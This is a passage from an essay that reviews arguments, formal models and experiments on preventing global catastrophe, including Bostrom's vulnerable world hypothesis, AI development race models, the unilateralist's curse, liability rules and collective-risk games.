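*An Unfit Future* (Coyne, 2018) draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas to challenge both the diagnosis and the remedy. Jonas argued that older ethical theories dealt with actions whose effects were near at hand, and that modern technology makes people responsible for the whole future of humanity. He agreed with Persson and Savulescu on this, but he thought technology has a momentum of its own and is not a neutral tool that does harm only when bad people use it. For example, he speculated that a centrally planned state would keep advancing its technology even without a Cold War, because central planning needs efficient transport, communications and administration.

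Coyne concludes that the ecological crisis is more complex than Persson and Savulescu suppose. He makes a similar point about nuclear weapons, arguing that the likelihood of their use depends on the military systems they are part of. If he is right, kinder people working in the same systems might do much the same damage. This objection to Persson and Savulescu's diagnosis could in principle be tested empirically, but Coyne's case for it rests on the philosophy of technology rather than measurements.

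Coyne also objects that moral enhancement, even if the treatments worked, would put more at stake than its defenders admit. At least one other philosopher has used Jonas's theory of responsibility to defend a state programme of enhancement, but Coyne replies that Jonas's essays on bioethics rule out such a programme. Someone could accept Coyne's argument and still fully agree that ordinary moral and social norms leave large risks unchecked.

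### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom looks for the gap in how the world polices and governs itself. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

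Nick Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept the secret for long. To persuade his colleagues not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, and others would have discovered the method anyway. Almost everyone would have obeyed laws against using such bombs, but the few who didn't would have destroyed many cities.

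The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
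- People's motives vary widely. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He distinguishes four ways a technology could cause it.

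| Type | How the danger arises | Bostrom's example | What might contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Policing that stops nearly every attempt, in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | Missile submarines become easy to track, so whichever side strikes first is safe | Global governance |
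| 2b | Very many people have incentives to do slight damage that adds up | A climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases | Global governance, with each state enforcing the rules at home |
| 0 | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden flaw | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into "strange matter" | More caution, if others do not rush ahead |

The examples are invented, but Bostrom links some of them to real events. In 1954, American scientists expected a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. In 1942, other scientists had calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately their calculation was correct.

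Bostrom considers changing people's motives, as Persson and Savulescu propose, and expects this to give only partial protection. For type 1, he estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take. Suppose that 1,000 people are willing, and that the number needed is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to a million. Three of the six ranges lie below 1,000, so the probability of devastation is 0.5. Halving the number willing to 500 lowers the probability to about 0.45, a fall of a tenth. If a million people were willing, halving their number would cut the risk by only a twentieth.

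More altruism would do little against type 2b either. Suppose half the world's population would take the damaging action if it saved them 1 percent of their income. Doubling that threshold to 2 percent would prevent disaster only if the saving were between 1 and 2 percent. More altruism could help much more with type 2a, where a change of attitude in two or three governments might be enough.

Nick Bostrom thinks stopping all invention would be unrealistic and itself a catastrophe, though he favours slowing some dangerous lines of research. He therefore looks to policing and global governance to reduce the remaining risk. To illustrate what sufficient policing might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and flags anything suspicious for an officer, who can send the police or a drone. He calculates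 that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 percent of world output. However, surveillance at home would not stop a government from launching a first strike. It might even make war more likely, since the bloodiest wars have relied on governments that were very good at controlling their own people. To prevent such wars, he thinks the world needs an authority, or at least a dominant power, that can compel states to cooperate.

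Waiting for a black ball to appear before building these institutions might not work. A surveillance system would take years to set up, and there could be only hours or days of warning. International agreements can take decades. Bostrom points out that even the obvious danger of nuclear war has produced only limited disarmament.

He admits that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it might keep power permanently. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His thought experiments show that a black ball is conceivable, and the history of the bomb suggests that humanity has been safe partly because of luck in physics, but neither gives a probability. The economist Robin Hanson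 (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable to anything like easy nuclear bombs, and warns about the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance.

### When the protection is the danger

Cremer and Kemp, who study existential risk, argue that measures meant to prevent a catastrophe can make one more likely. They call this "response risk" and think much of their field ignores it. They worry most about the "Stomp Reflex", in which a government uses an emergency to extend its authority. Emergency powers exempt a government from some of the laws and oversight that normally restrain it. People accept more of these powers the more frightened they are, and extinction is the most frightening threat. Powers that were meant to be temporary often become permanent. Eventually, nobody may be able to stop the people who control the most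 dangerous technologies.

They support this with several kinds of evidence:

- In history, emergency powers helped to turn the Weimar Republic into the Nazi regime. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions broadly underpin the country's present surveillance network.
- One study of natural disasters found that the more emergency provisions a government used, the more people died, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster.
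- Research on disasters suggests that mass panic is a myth, whereas panic among people in authority is a real risk.
- The threat of nuclear war led the United States to let one person, the president, order a nuclear attack. It also led to unprecedented military secrecy, which did little that is certain to stop the weapons from spreading but did weaken democratic control over them.
- There is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States.

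The nuclear example is the most relevant because it is a real response to a threat on this scale, and it shows that such a response can concentrate power. It is harder to say whether the response also raised the probability of nuclear war, since nobody knows what would have happened under a slower and more open system of command. The disaster study comes closest to measuring an effect on deaths, but governments may use more powers when a disaster is going badly in ways that its size and severity don't capture. In the historical cases, emergency powers did lasting damage, but estimating how often that happens would also require counting the emergencies after which governments gave the powers back.

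Cremer and Kemp apply the argument directly to Bostrom. They call surveillance his "preferred solution", which overstates his position, since he declines to weigh its costs and benefits. They argue more carefully that his intentions matter little, because he published policy implications in a policy journal and an aspiring autocrat could quote them. They add that the main creators of catastrophic hazards are armed forces, large technology firms and powerful states, and that these organisations would often run the surveillance. They also think he and others give up too quickly on banning dangerous technologies.

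A rough calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a type 1 technology has probability v of appearing this century and would certainly cause a catastrophe without mass surveillance, which would prevent the catastrophe four times out of five. Surveillance then prevents a catastrophe with probability 0.8 × v. If it also adds a probability t of permanent tyranny, and we count tyranny as equally bad, surveillance is worth having only if t is less than 0.8 × v. That limit is 8 percent if v is 10 percent, and 0.8 percent if v is 1 percent. Bostrom gives no estimate of v, Cremer and Kemp give none of t, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure either.

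Cremer and Kemp's remedy is more democracy. They want citizens' assemblies to examine any proposal for reducing existential risk, partly because people who would bear a risk are unlikely to tolerate extreme measures. As evidence, they say democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war. Their view contradicts that of Savulescu and Persson, who expect voters to choose badly. But famines are much smaller and more visible than existential risks, and the country that gave one person control of its nuclear weapons was a democracy. Cremer and Kemp would answer that all existing democracies, including that one, are deeply imperfect.

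### A crime of endangering humanity

A narrower proposal is to fill a gap in the criminal law. In *Endangering Humanity*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017) argues for a new international crime of "postericide", which she defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". International law already covers genocide and crimes against humanity, but according to McKinnon it doesn't make it a crime to create a danger. International law also requires intention, so recklessness isn't enough. Many national legal systems do punish people for creating danger, and her model is drunk driving, where a driver over the limit is guilty even if he hits no one.

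Conduct is postericidal if it creates or worsens an "extinction mechanism", a process that would wipe out humanity if it continued. McKinnon gives two imaginary examples. In one, a president who denies climate change withdraws the United States from the Paris Agreement, China follows, and the world eventually warms by 7°C. In the other, a fossil-fuel company cools the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Decades later the company collapses, the spraying stops, and temperatures rise sharply. The crime would apply to leaders like these, although courts would need a principle for holding individuals liable for what a state or company does. In her view, ordinary people who emit greenhouse gases in their daily lives do nothing wrong. She therefore leaves in place much of the everyday morality that Persson and Savulescu want to revise.

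Such a law could deter reckless people, even though its worst violation would leave no court to punish it. McKinnon's definition avoids part of this problem because prosecutors needn't wait for the catastrophe. Reckless acts also usually don't end in disaster. If an experiment has a 1 percent chance of destroying humanity, there is a 99 percent chance that courts will still exist afterwards, so the threat of punishment keeps almost all its force. It would do little to deter someone who means to destroy humanity and expects to succeed. Bostrom makes a similar point about the apocalyptic residual, whom deterrence would not stop even if the police caught every one of them.

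So the law could at most deter reckless people, and only if they thought a conviction was likely. That is doubtful, since the institutions of international criminal law are, by McKinnon's own description, decentralised and weak, and the likely defendants are among the most powerful people in the world. It would also be difficult to prove that an act was dangerous enough to count. Legislators can set a blood alcohol limit for drivers by looking at how many people drivers kill at each level, but there are no such records for extinction. McKinnon replies that one can know that an act makes a disaster more likely without knowing by how much, provided that the mechanism is well understood. This reply works better for greenhouse gases than for a new technology that nobody understands well enough yet to say how it would cause harm.

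McKinnon argues that the danger of near extinction undermines the security on which everybody's basic rights depend, and that a trial publicly expresses humanity's condemnation of those who create it. This is a moral argument that doesn't rest on deterrence, so it could succeed even if the law never changed anyone's behaviour. She offers no evidence on the empirical question of whether the law would make humanity safer, and she admits that it might increase the danger. Like the laboratory directors who conceal a leak because they fear prison, the people responsible might go to great lengths to hide what they were doing. In that case, she accepts, there is an argument for leaving the law as it is.

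## What formal models say about when rules help and when they backfire

Economists and philosophers often use formal models to work out whether a rule such as McKinnon's would do more good than harm. They write down what people want, know and can do, then calculate how the rule would change people's behaviour. The conclusion follows from these assumptions, but no calculation can show that the assumptions are true. Models are mainly useful for identifying which facts determine whether a rule makes people safer.

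### Races to be first

One common fear is that developers who compete to be first will neglect safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race to build the first powerful AI, though they think the model also fits other technologies in which coming first is a great advantage. They make these assumptions:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ.
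- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e. The number e is the enmity between teams. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

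The number μ represents how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If μ is large, teams differ so much in skill that cutting corners seldom changes who wins.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win replaces a rival's success with its own, which is worth s × e to the team. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and each of those wins is now more likely to end in disaster by ε. The gain equals the loss at s = μ/(en), so the team cuts safety to that level, or stays at s = 1 if μ/(en) is above 1. When μ/(en) is below 1, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them.

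Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
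| 0.5 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Anything that lowers enmity makes the race safer, such as joint projects or shared discoveries. Merging teams nearly always helps too. (The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and with more teams in the race a weak one is less likely to win.)

The race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but a team that knows a rival is close behind will cut corners. The effect of a rule requiring teams to publish their progress therefore depends on what they knew before. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 each, the rule lowers the probability of disaster from 0.56 to 0.42 if they knew only their own capability, but raises it from 0 to 0.42 if they knew nothing. Even when each team knew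 its own capability, the rule can raise the probability if enmity (e) is high and skill (μ) matters more, as when it rises from 0.33 to 0.42 with e = 1 and μ = 2.

Their model contains no safety rule, but one is easy to add. Suppose that no team knows its own capability or any other team's, and a regulator requires every team to adopt the same, higher level of safety. All scores fall by the same amount, so the same team wins as before, and a disaster is less likely. Every team would welcome this rule, but each could still gain by secretly breaking it, so somebody has to enforce it.

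A rule that binds only some of the teams can lower the probability of disaster even if, as opponents of national regulation often warn, it helps a less careful team win. Without a rule, two teams that know nothing about capabilities, with μ = 1 and e = 1, each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 0.5. If one country forces its team to be completely safe, the other team does best by choosing a safety level of about 0.82. That team then wins two-thirds of the time, but the probability of disaster falls to 0.12, because a team with a slower rival has less reason to take risks.

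The warning is correct under other assumptions. Suppose the foreign team keeps its safety at 0.2 whatever its rival does, and the rule raises the home team's safety from 0.6 to 1. The probability of disaster then rises from 0.73 to 0.78. A one-sided rule can backfire if the teams outside it are much more reckless than those it covers and don't become more careful when the competition weakens.

The most important assumption is that precautions slow a team down. If careful teams built systems that worked better and sold sooner, teams would have little reason to compete by cutting precautions.

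### When regulation helps a race and when it only slows it

In that model, speed is useful only for beating a rival. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) also counts the benefit of getting a technology sooner, so it finds cases in which a safety rule does more harm than good.

In their model, a team needs W rounds of work to win a large prize B. A safe team pays a cost in every round. An unsafe team avoids that cost and works s times as fast, but with probability p it loses everything it has gained. The researchers then simulate a population in which teams tend to copy those that have earned more.

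If the prize is close and much larger than the earnings along the way, the outcome depends on two conditions. Two safe teams share the prize after W rounds. Two unsafe teams share it s times as fast, but each loses its gains with probability p. Safety is therefore better for both if s × (1 − p) is less than 1, that is, if p is greater than 1 − 1/s. However, an unsafe team that races a safe one takes the whole prize, so safe behaviour spreads through the population only if p meets the stricter condition of being greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

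If unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast, there are three zones:

| Probability that an unsafe team loses everything | Better for the teams together | Behaviour that spreads | Effect of requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little, since teams are careful anyway |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Teams gain |
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Teams lose |

With more than two teams, the middle zone grows, because one reckless team is enough to beat all the careful ones. But when the prize is very distant, teams earn most of their income from products they sell along the way, and they lose that income if customers or regulators catch them being unsafe. Han and colleagues find that teams can then become more cautious than is good for them, and that weaker monitoring would raise their average earnings.

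This case against regulation depends heavily on how much harm a disaster does. In the basic model, an unsafe team that has a disaster loses only its own gains. The same zones appear in short races when competitors share the loss, but a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who were never in the race. Suppose a disaster also does outsiders harm equal to 100 times the value of the prize. Going unsafe then benefits everyone combined only if p is below about 0.3 percent, rather than 33 percent. For technologies that could kill a large share of humanity, the zone in which a safety rule merely slows useful work is therefore very small.

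Even where the zone is larger, regulators seldom know whether they are in it. The effects of a technology are hard to predict until it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to control. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) look for a rule that works without this knowledge. In their model, two teams can each offer to be safe before a race. If both offer, the agreement binds them, and either the partner or an outside institution can impose a penalty that slows down a team that breaks it. Teams that made no promise can take risks without punishment.

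When the risk is low, most of the simulated teams decline to promise and get on with their work. Punishing all risk-taking at that level makes many of them too careful if the punishment is effective and easy to impose. When the risk is in the middle zone, most teams promise and keep their word, because teams willing to promise are careful only with partners who promise too, so a team that refuses can't take advantage of a careful rival.

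The paper's title may mislead, because a voluntary commitment usually means a safety promise by a company or state that no court or regulator can enforce. In this model, teams choose whether to promise, but those that break a promise are punished. When the penalty is weak or costly to impose, some teams promise and then cheat. The model is therefore better evidence for contracts than for pledges. Its teams are also all simulated and copy whoever earns most, and only experiments can show whether people in a race behave like this.

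### One optimist is enough

People can also cause a catastrophe when nobody is competing and everybody means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

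The general problem is that any one of n people can take an action that affects everyone. Suppose the action is in fact harmful, and each person has a probability p of wrongly judging it to be good. If they judge independently and act on their own judgement, the probability that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person has a 5 percent chance of making the mistake (p = 0.05), the chance that at least one person acts is about 40 percent in a group of ten (1 − 0.95^10) and 92 percent in a group of fifty. The risk grows even though no individual is more reckless, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. This effect is called the unilateralist's curse. By the jury theorem, a larger group has a more reliable majority, but it also has more extreme opinions, and the curse arises when the most extreme opinion is enough to decide the outcome.

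Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", by which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They suggest several ways to follow it:

- People can share their evidence before deciding. This may not be possible if they don't know who the others are, or if the evidence is itself the dangerous secret.
- Each can demand stronger evidence the more people there are who could act. This needs no communication, but it does need some difficult statistics.
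- They can hold a vote and obey the result. In the example with ten people, at least six would have to make the mistake for a majority to approve the action, and the probability of this is about 3 in a million.
- They can defer to an existing law or custom that settles who decides. Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest person may decide, the probability falls from 40 percent to 5 percent.

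Bostrom and colleagues sum up this deference as "comply in action, defy in thought". People may still believe the group is wrong, as long as they don't act on that belief.

The calculation depends most on the assumption that people make their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same adviser, they are right or wrong together, and the probability that somebody acts is 5 percent with or without a vote. The curse is strongest, and voting helps most, when people have different sources of information.

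Deferring to the group can prevent good actions. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't, so a rule of deferring to the group seems to imply that he should have kept quiet. Suppose ten employees know of a danger the public should know about, but the evidence is hard to interpret, and each has only a 30 percent chance of realising how serious it is. If each acts on their own judgement, the probability that somebody speaks out is 97 percent. If they all follow the majority, it is 5 percent. Deference therefore makes people safer when most of the group are likely to be right, but it can be very dangerous when most are likely to be wrong.

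Rules that require everyone's consent can also block useful safeguards. Suppose ten countries must all agree before a safeguard takes effect, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. There is again a 40 percent chance that at least one will make this mistake, which is enough to block the safeguard. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and mention vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as a possible example. Whether a veto makes the world safer therefore depends on whether it applies to dangerous projects or to protective measures.

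They admit that always following the principle might not have made things better, since mavericks have often been responsible for progress. They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, such as Thomas Austin, who introduced rabbits to Australia in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, counters that dissenters already face plenty of pressure, from loyalty to their friends to lost promotions and prison, and that a norm of conformity would add to it. Its author accepts the need for caution about weapons technology but thinks the harms there are already well understood.

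The curse also matters less when later checks can catch a mistake. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that a chemist whose computer finds a promising malaria drug but flags possible side effects should still pass it on, because later tests exist to catch dangerous drugs. He thinks society handles many such situations well without anybody reasoning about the curse, and that the curse is most serious for new technologies, poorly regulated fields, and small probabilities of enormous harm. His example of the last is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous. When critics challenged it, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, practices that scientists had developed for ordinary research risks.

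### Safer to use, and used more

A rule can also make each use of a technology safer and still increase the total danger. This can happen through risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safeguard makes an activity safer or makes it seem safer. Suppose laboratories carry out 1,000 experiments a year with a dangerous virus, each with a 10-in-a-million chance of letting it escape. A new equipment rule cuts that chance by 30 percent, to 7 in a million, but reassured funders then pay for 1,500 experiments a year. The expected number of escapes per year rises by 5 percent, from 0.0100 to 0.0105.

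When a rule cuts the danger per use by a fraction r, total danger rises only if use grows by more than r/(1 − r). About 43 percent more use would cancel a 30 percent cut, while cancelling a 90 percent cut would take ten times as much use. Weak rules that greatly reassure people are therefore much more likely to backfire than strong ones.

Growth on this scale is possible but needs an explanation. People limit an activity for many reasons other than danger, such as its price and the time it takes. Suppose fear of an accident makes up a tenth of what deters a laboratory from running an experiment. Making the experiment 30 percent safer then reduces the total deterrent by only 3 percent, which would seldom lead a laboratory to run 43 percent more experiments. The increase is more plausible if danger was the main obstacle, for example because a government had suspended the research until it was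 safe.

The best-known evidence comes from road safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully, so that extra deaths among pedestrians and others cancelled out the lives saved inside cars. Later research on seat-belt laws has mostly found that they reduce deaths overall, which suggests that drivers compensate only partly, if at all. Compensation could be stronger in laboratories than on the roads, because a driver who takes more risks can die as a result, whereas a funder who pays for more virus experiments bears almost none of the extra danger.

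The most important assumption is that the rule causes the growth. If the number of experiments would have risen to 1,500 anyway, the correct baseline is 0.015 escapes a year, and the rule has lowered the danger by 30 percent. Someone who compares only the years before and after the rule would conclude that it had failed.

### Harm too large to pay for

A law could discourage laboratories from experimenting carelessly or too often by making them pay for the accidents they cause. A laboratory that had to pay for all the harm it did would take any precaution that cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent. But a laboratory can't pay more than it has, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines the effect of this limit. An injurer with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because it loses everything in either case.

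Suppose a firm has assets of $100 million and could cause an accident that does $10 billion of harm. A safety system costing $5 million would cut the probability of the accident from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent. That would prevent $10 million of expected harm, so the firm ought to buy the system. But the firm can lose only $100 million, so the system reduces its own expected loss by only $100,000. It won't buy the system, even if the legislature doubles the damages. Such a firm may also take up activities that it should avoid altogether. Shavell's example is an electricity company that builds a nuclear plant because its own losses can't exceed its assets.

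The type of liability makes some difference. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires, so it gains more by taking care. In the example, buying the required system saves the firm the whole expected payment of $200,000 under the negligence rule, but only half of it under strict liability. The firm would therefore buy a $150,000 system only under the negligence rule, and would not buy a $5 million system under either. But because careful firms pay nothing under the negligence rule for the harm they still cause, even rich ones may do too much of a dangerous activity.

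Firms with few assets also have little reason to insure themselves. If a firm with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of insurance, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses it would never have had to pay. Governments therefore sometimes require dangerous businesses to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares these two remedies.

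Suppose a person with $100,000 has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected payment is $1,000, although the expected harm is $10,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, so they take more of the harm into account when deciding whether to go ahead. If the insurer can see how careful they are, it will also charge them less for being careful. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would then save them $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected payments without insurance.

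Compulsory insurance can backfire if the insurer can't see how careful its customers are. Customers have less reason to prevent an accident when the insurer pays for it, and paying the premium leaves them with less to lose. A minimum asset requirement may then be better, because it keeps out people with little at stake without making anyone else less careful. Both remedies also exclude some people who can't afford to take part but whose activity would do more good than harm. Shavell therefore finds that the best minimum is lower than the full possible harm.

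These remedies can't close the gap between harm and assets in a catastrophe. No insurer could pay for the deaths of a billion people, and no firm could meet a requirement to hold enough assets to do so. Raising firms' liability may add to the danger if they respond by moving their most hazardous work into subsidiaries that own almost nothing. The same limit applies to laws that make AI developers liable for what their systems do. Shavell lists direct safety regulation among the alternatives. Its advantage is that it works before the accident, while the firm still has money to spend on precautions.

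His conclusions depend most on the assumption that injurers care only about what they can be made to pay. Managers may also fear prison, disgrace or their own deaths, and none of these depends on how much the firm owns. A criminal law like McKinnon's could therefore deter people whom civil liability doesn't.

### How long a safeguard lasts

The models discussed so far concern a single race, decision or accident. But humanity has to survive one century after another, so a rule that works well but soon disappears may do little for its chances. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 percent per century. The probability of surviving ten centuries is then 0.8^10, or about 10.7 percent. An institution that halves the risk for one century and then collapses raises this probability to only 12.1 percent, while one that halves the risk in all ten centuries raises it to 34.9 percent.

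A modest rule can therefore do more good than a strong one if it lasts longer. Cutting each century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, for all ten centuries gives a survival probability of 0.137, compared with 0.134 for eliminating the risk in a single century.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses models of this kind to estimate the value of reducing existential risk. The simplest assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value v, and that the risk per century is a constant r. The expected value of the future is then v × (1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 percent, this is only four times the value of one century, because humanity will probably not last much longer than four centuries. At 0.1 percent, it is nearly a thousand times the value of one century.

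Thorstad shows that an action that reduces the risk by a fraction f in this century alone is worth f × v, where v is the value of one century, whatever the level of risk. Halving the risk is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1. When the risk is high, there is more danger to remove, but humanity is also more likely to die out soon afterwards, and these effects cancel exactly. In this model, protecting humanity is therefore no more valuable in a very dangerous world, although people often assume it is far more valuable.

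The value rises if the reduction lasts. At a risk of 20 percent, halving it for different lengths of time has these expected values:

| How long the risk is halved | Value, in centuries like the present one |
|---|---|
| 1 century | 0.5 |
| 5 centuries | 2.0 |
| 10 centuries | 3.3 |
| For ever | 5.0 |

Even permanently halving the risk is worth only five centuries, because the remaining risk of 10 percent is still likely to end humanity soon. To be worth much more, an institution would have to remove nearly all of the risk and keep doing so for a very long time. Thorstad thinks an institution might last several centuries, but doubts that one founded today would still exist, or have successors, in millions of years. The value is higher if later centuries are better than this one, for example because more people live in them. But if the risk is high, the value stays fairly modest unless the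 improvement is very fast.

The most important assumption is that the danger never goes away by itself. Some writers, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, have suggested that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which new technologies have made the present unusually dangerous but the risk will drop to a low level if people learn to control them. Suppose the risk is 20 percent in this century and 0.1 percent in every later one. Halving the risk for this century alone then adds 100 centuries to humanity's expected survival, compared with half a century if the risk stayed at 20 percent. A treaty could therefore be extremely valuable even if it lasted only until 2100. Thorstad argues that there isn't good evidence for such a drop in risk. If he is right, people who want to protect humanity should care more about how long their institutions will last.

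A temporary safeguard can do harm if it increases later danger, as McKinnon's planet-cooling company does. Suppose an institution cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 10 percent for one century, but its collapse raises the risk to 30 percent in the next century, after which the risk returns to 20 percent. The probability of surviving all ten centuries is then 0.106, slightly lower than without the institution.

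## What controlled experiments show

The people in these models behave as the modeller assumes. Experimenters instead pay real people to play a game, change one of its rules, and see whether behaviour changes. If they randomly assign players to the old or new rule, they can attribute a large enough difference in behaviour to the rule.

### A group that must pay to avoid a loss

Many of these experiments use a collective-risk game, in which a group must jointly pay enough to avoid a probable loss to all its members. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, introduced it with these rules:

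- Six students each receive €40.
- In each of ten rounds, every student anonymously pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common account.
- By the end, the account must hold at least €120. That is €20 per player, or €2 per round.
- If the group reaches the target, each player keeps whatever they have not paid in. If it falls short, they lose what they have left with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, which they know from the start.

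Ten groups played at each level of risk.

| Chance of losing what is left | Groups that reached €120 | Average earnings if everyone pays €20 | Average earnings if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

At a risk of 10 percent, players earn more on average if their group misses the target, and unsurprisingly every group missed it. At 50 percent, they earn the same on average either way. Everyone is clearly better off reaching the target only at 90 percent, and even then half the groups failed. Most of those groups fell just short, which is the worst way to fail because the players had contributed nearly the full amount and then usually lost the rest of their money.

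Some groups failed at 90 percent risk because each player does best if somebody else makes up the shortfall. The players could not talk or make agreements, and nobody punished those who paid too little, so the game provides a baseline for experiments that add these things. The baseline is rough because five successes in only ten groups could plausibly reflect a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent.

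### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Players in this game know exactly how much they must pay to be safe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when they don't. They divided 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1, and every chip paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost a further sum. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged to buy a certain number of chips, but neither was binding.

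Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips and that failure would cost each member €15. Others knew only a range for the loss (€10 to €20), for the threshold (100 to 200 chips), or for both. A spinning wheel determined the unknown figures after the students had bought their chips.

| What the group did not know | Average pledged by the group | Average bought by the group | Groups that avoided the loss |
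|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the threshold made cooperation collapse, while uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation. A known threshold makes every chip decisive. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have bought 135 chips, the last player can avoid a €15 loss by spending €6 on 15 chips. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, an additional expensive chip lowers the probability of the loss by only 1 percentage point. The chip costs €1 and is worth €2 to the whole group, but its buyer gains only €0.15 from the lower risk and the €0.05 that every chip pays each player.

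A better estimate of the threshold would help only if it were very precise. By the same arithmetic, a selfish player would buy an expensive chip only if the possible thresholds spanned less than about 16 chips, instead of 100.

When groups knew the threshold, 98 percent of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when they didn't, about four-fifths bought fewer. Most players therefore kept an unenforceable pledge when breaking it would probably have brought the loss on themselves, and broke it when it wouldn't. In each of the two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold, one player bought far fewer chips than pledged.

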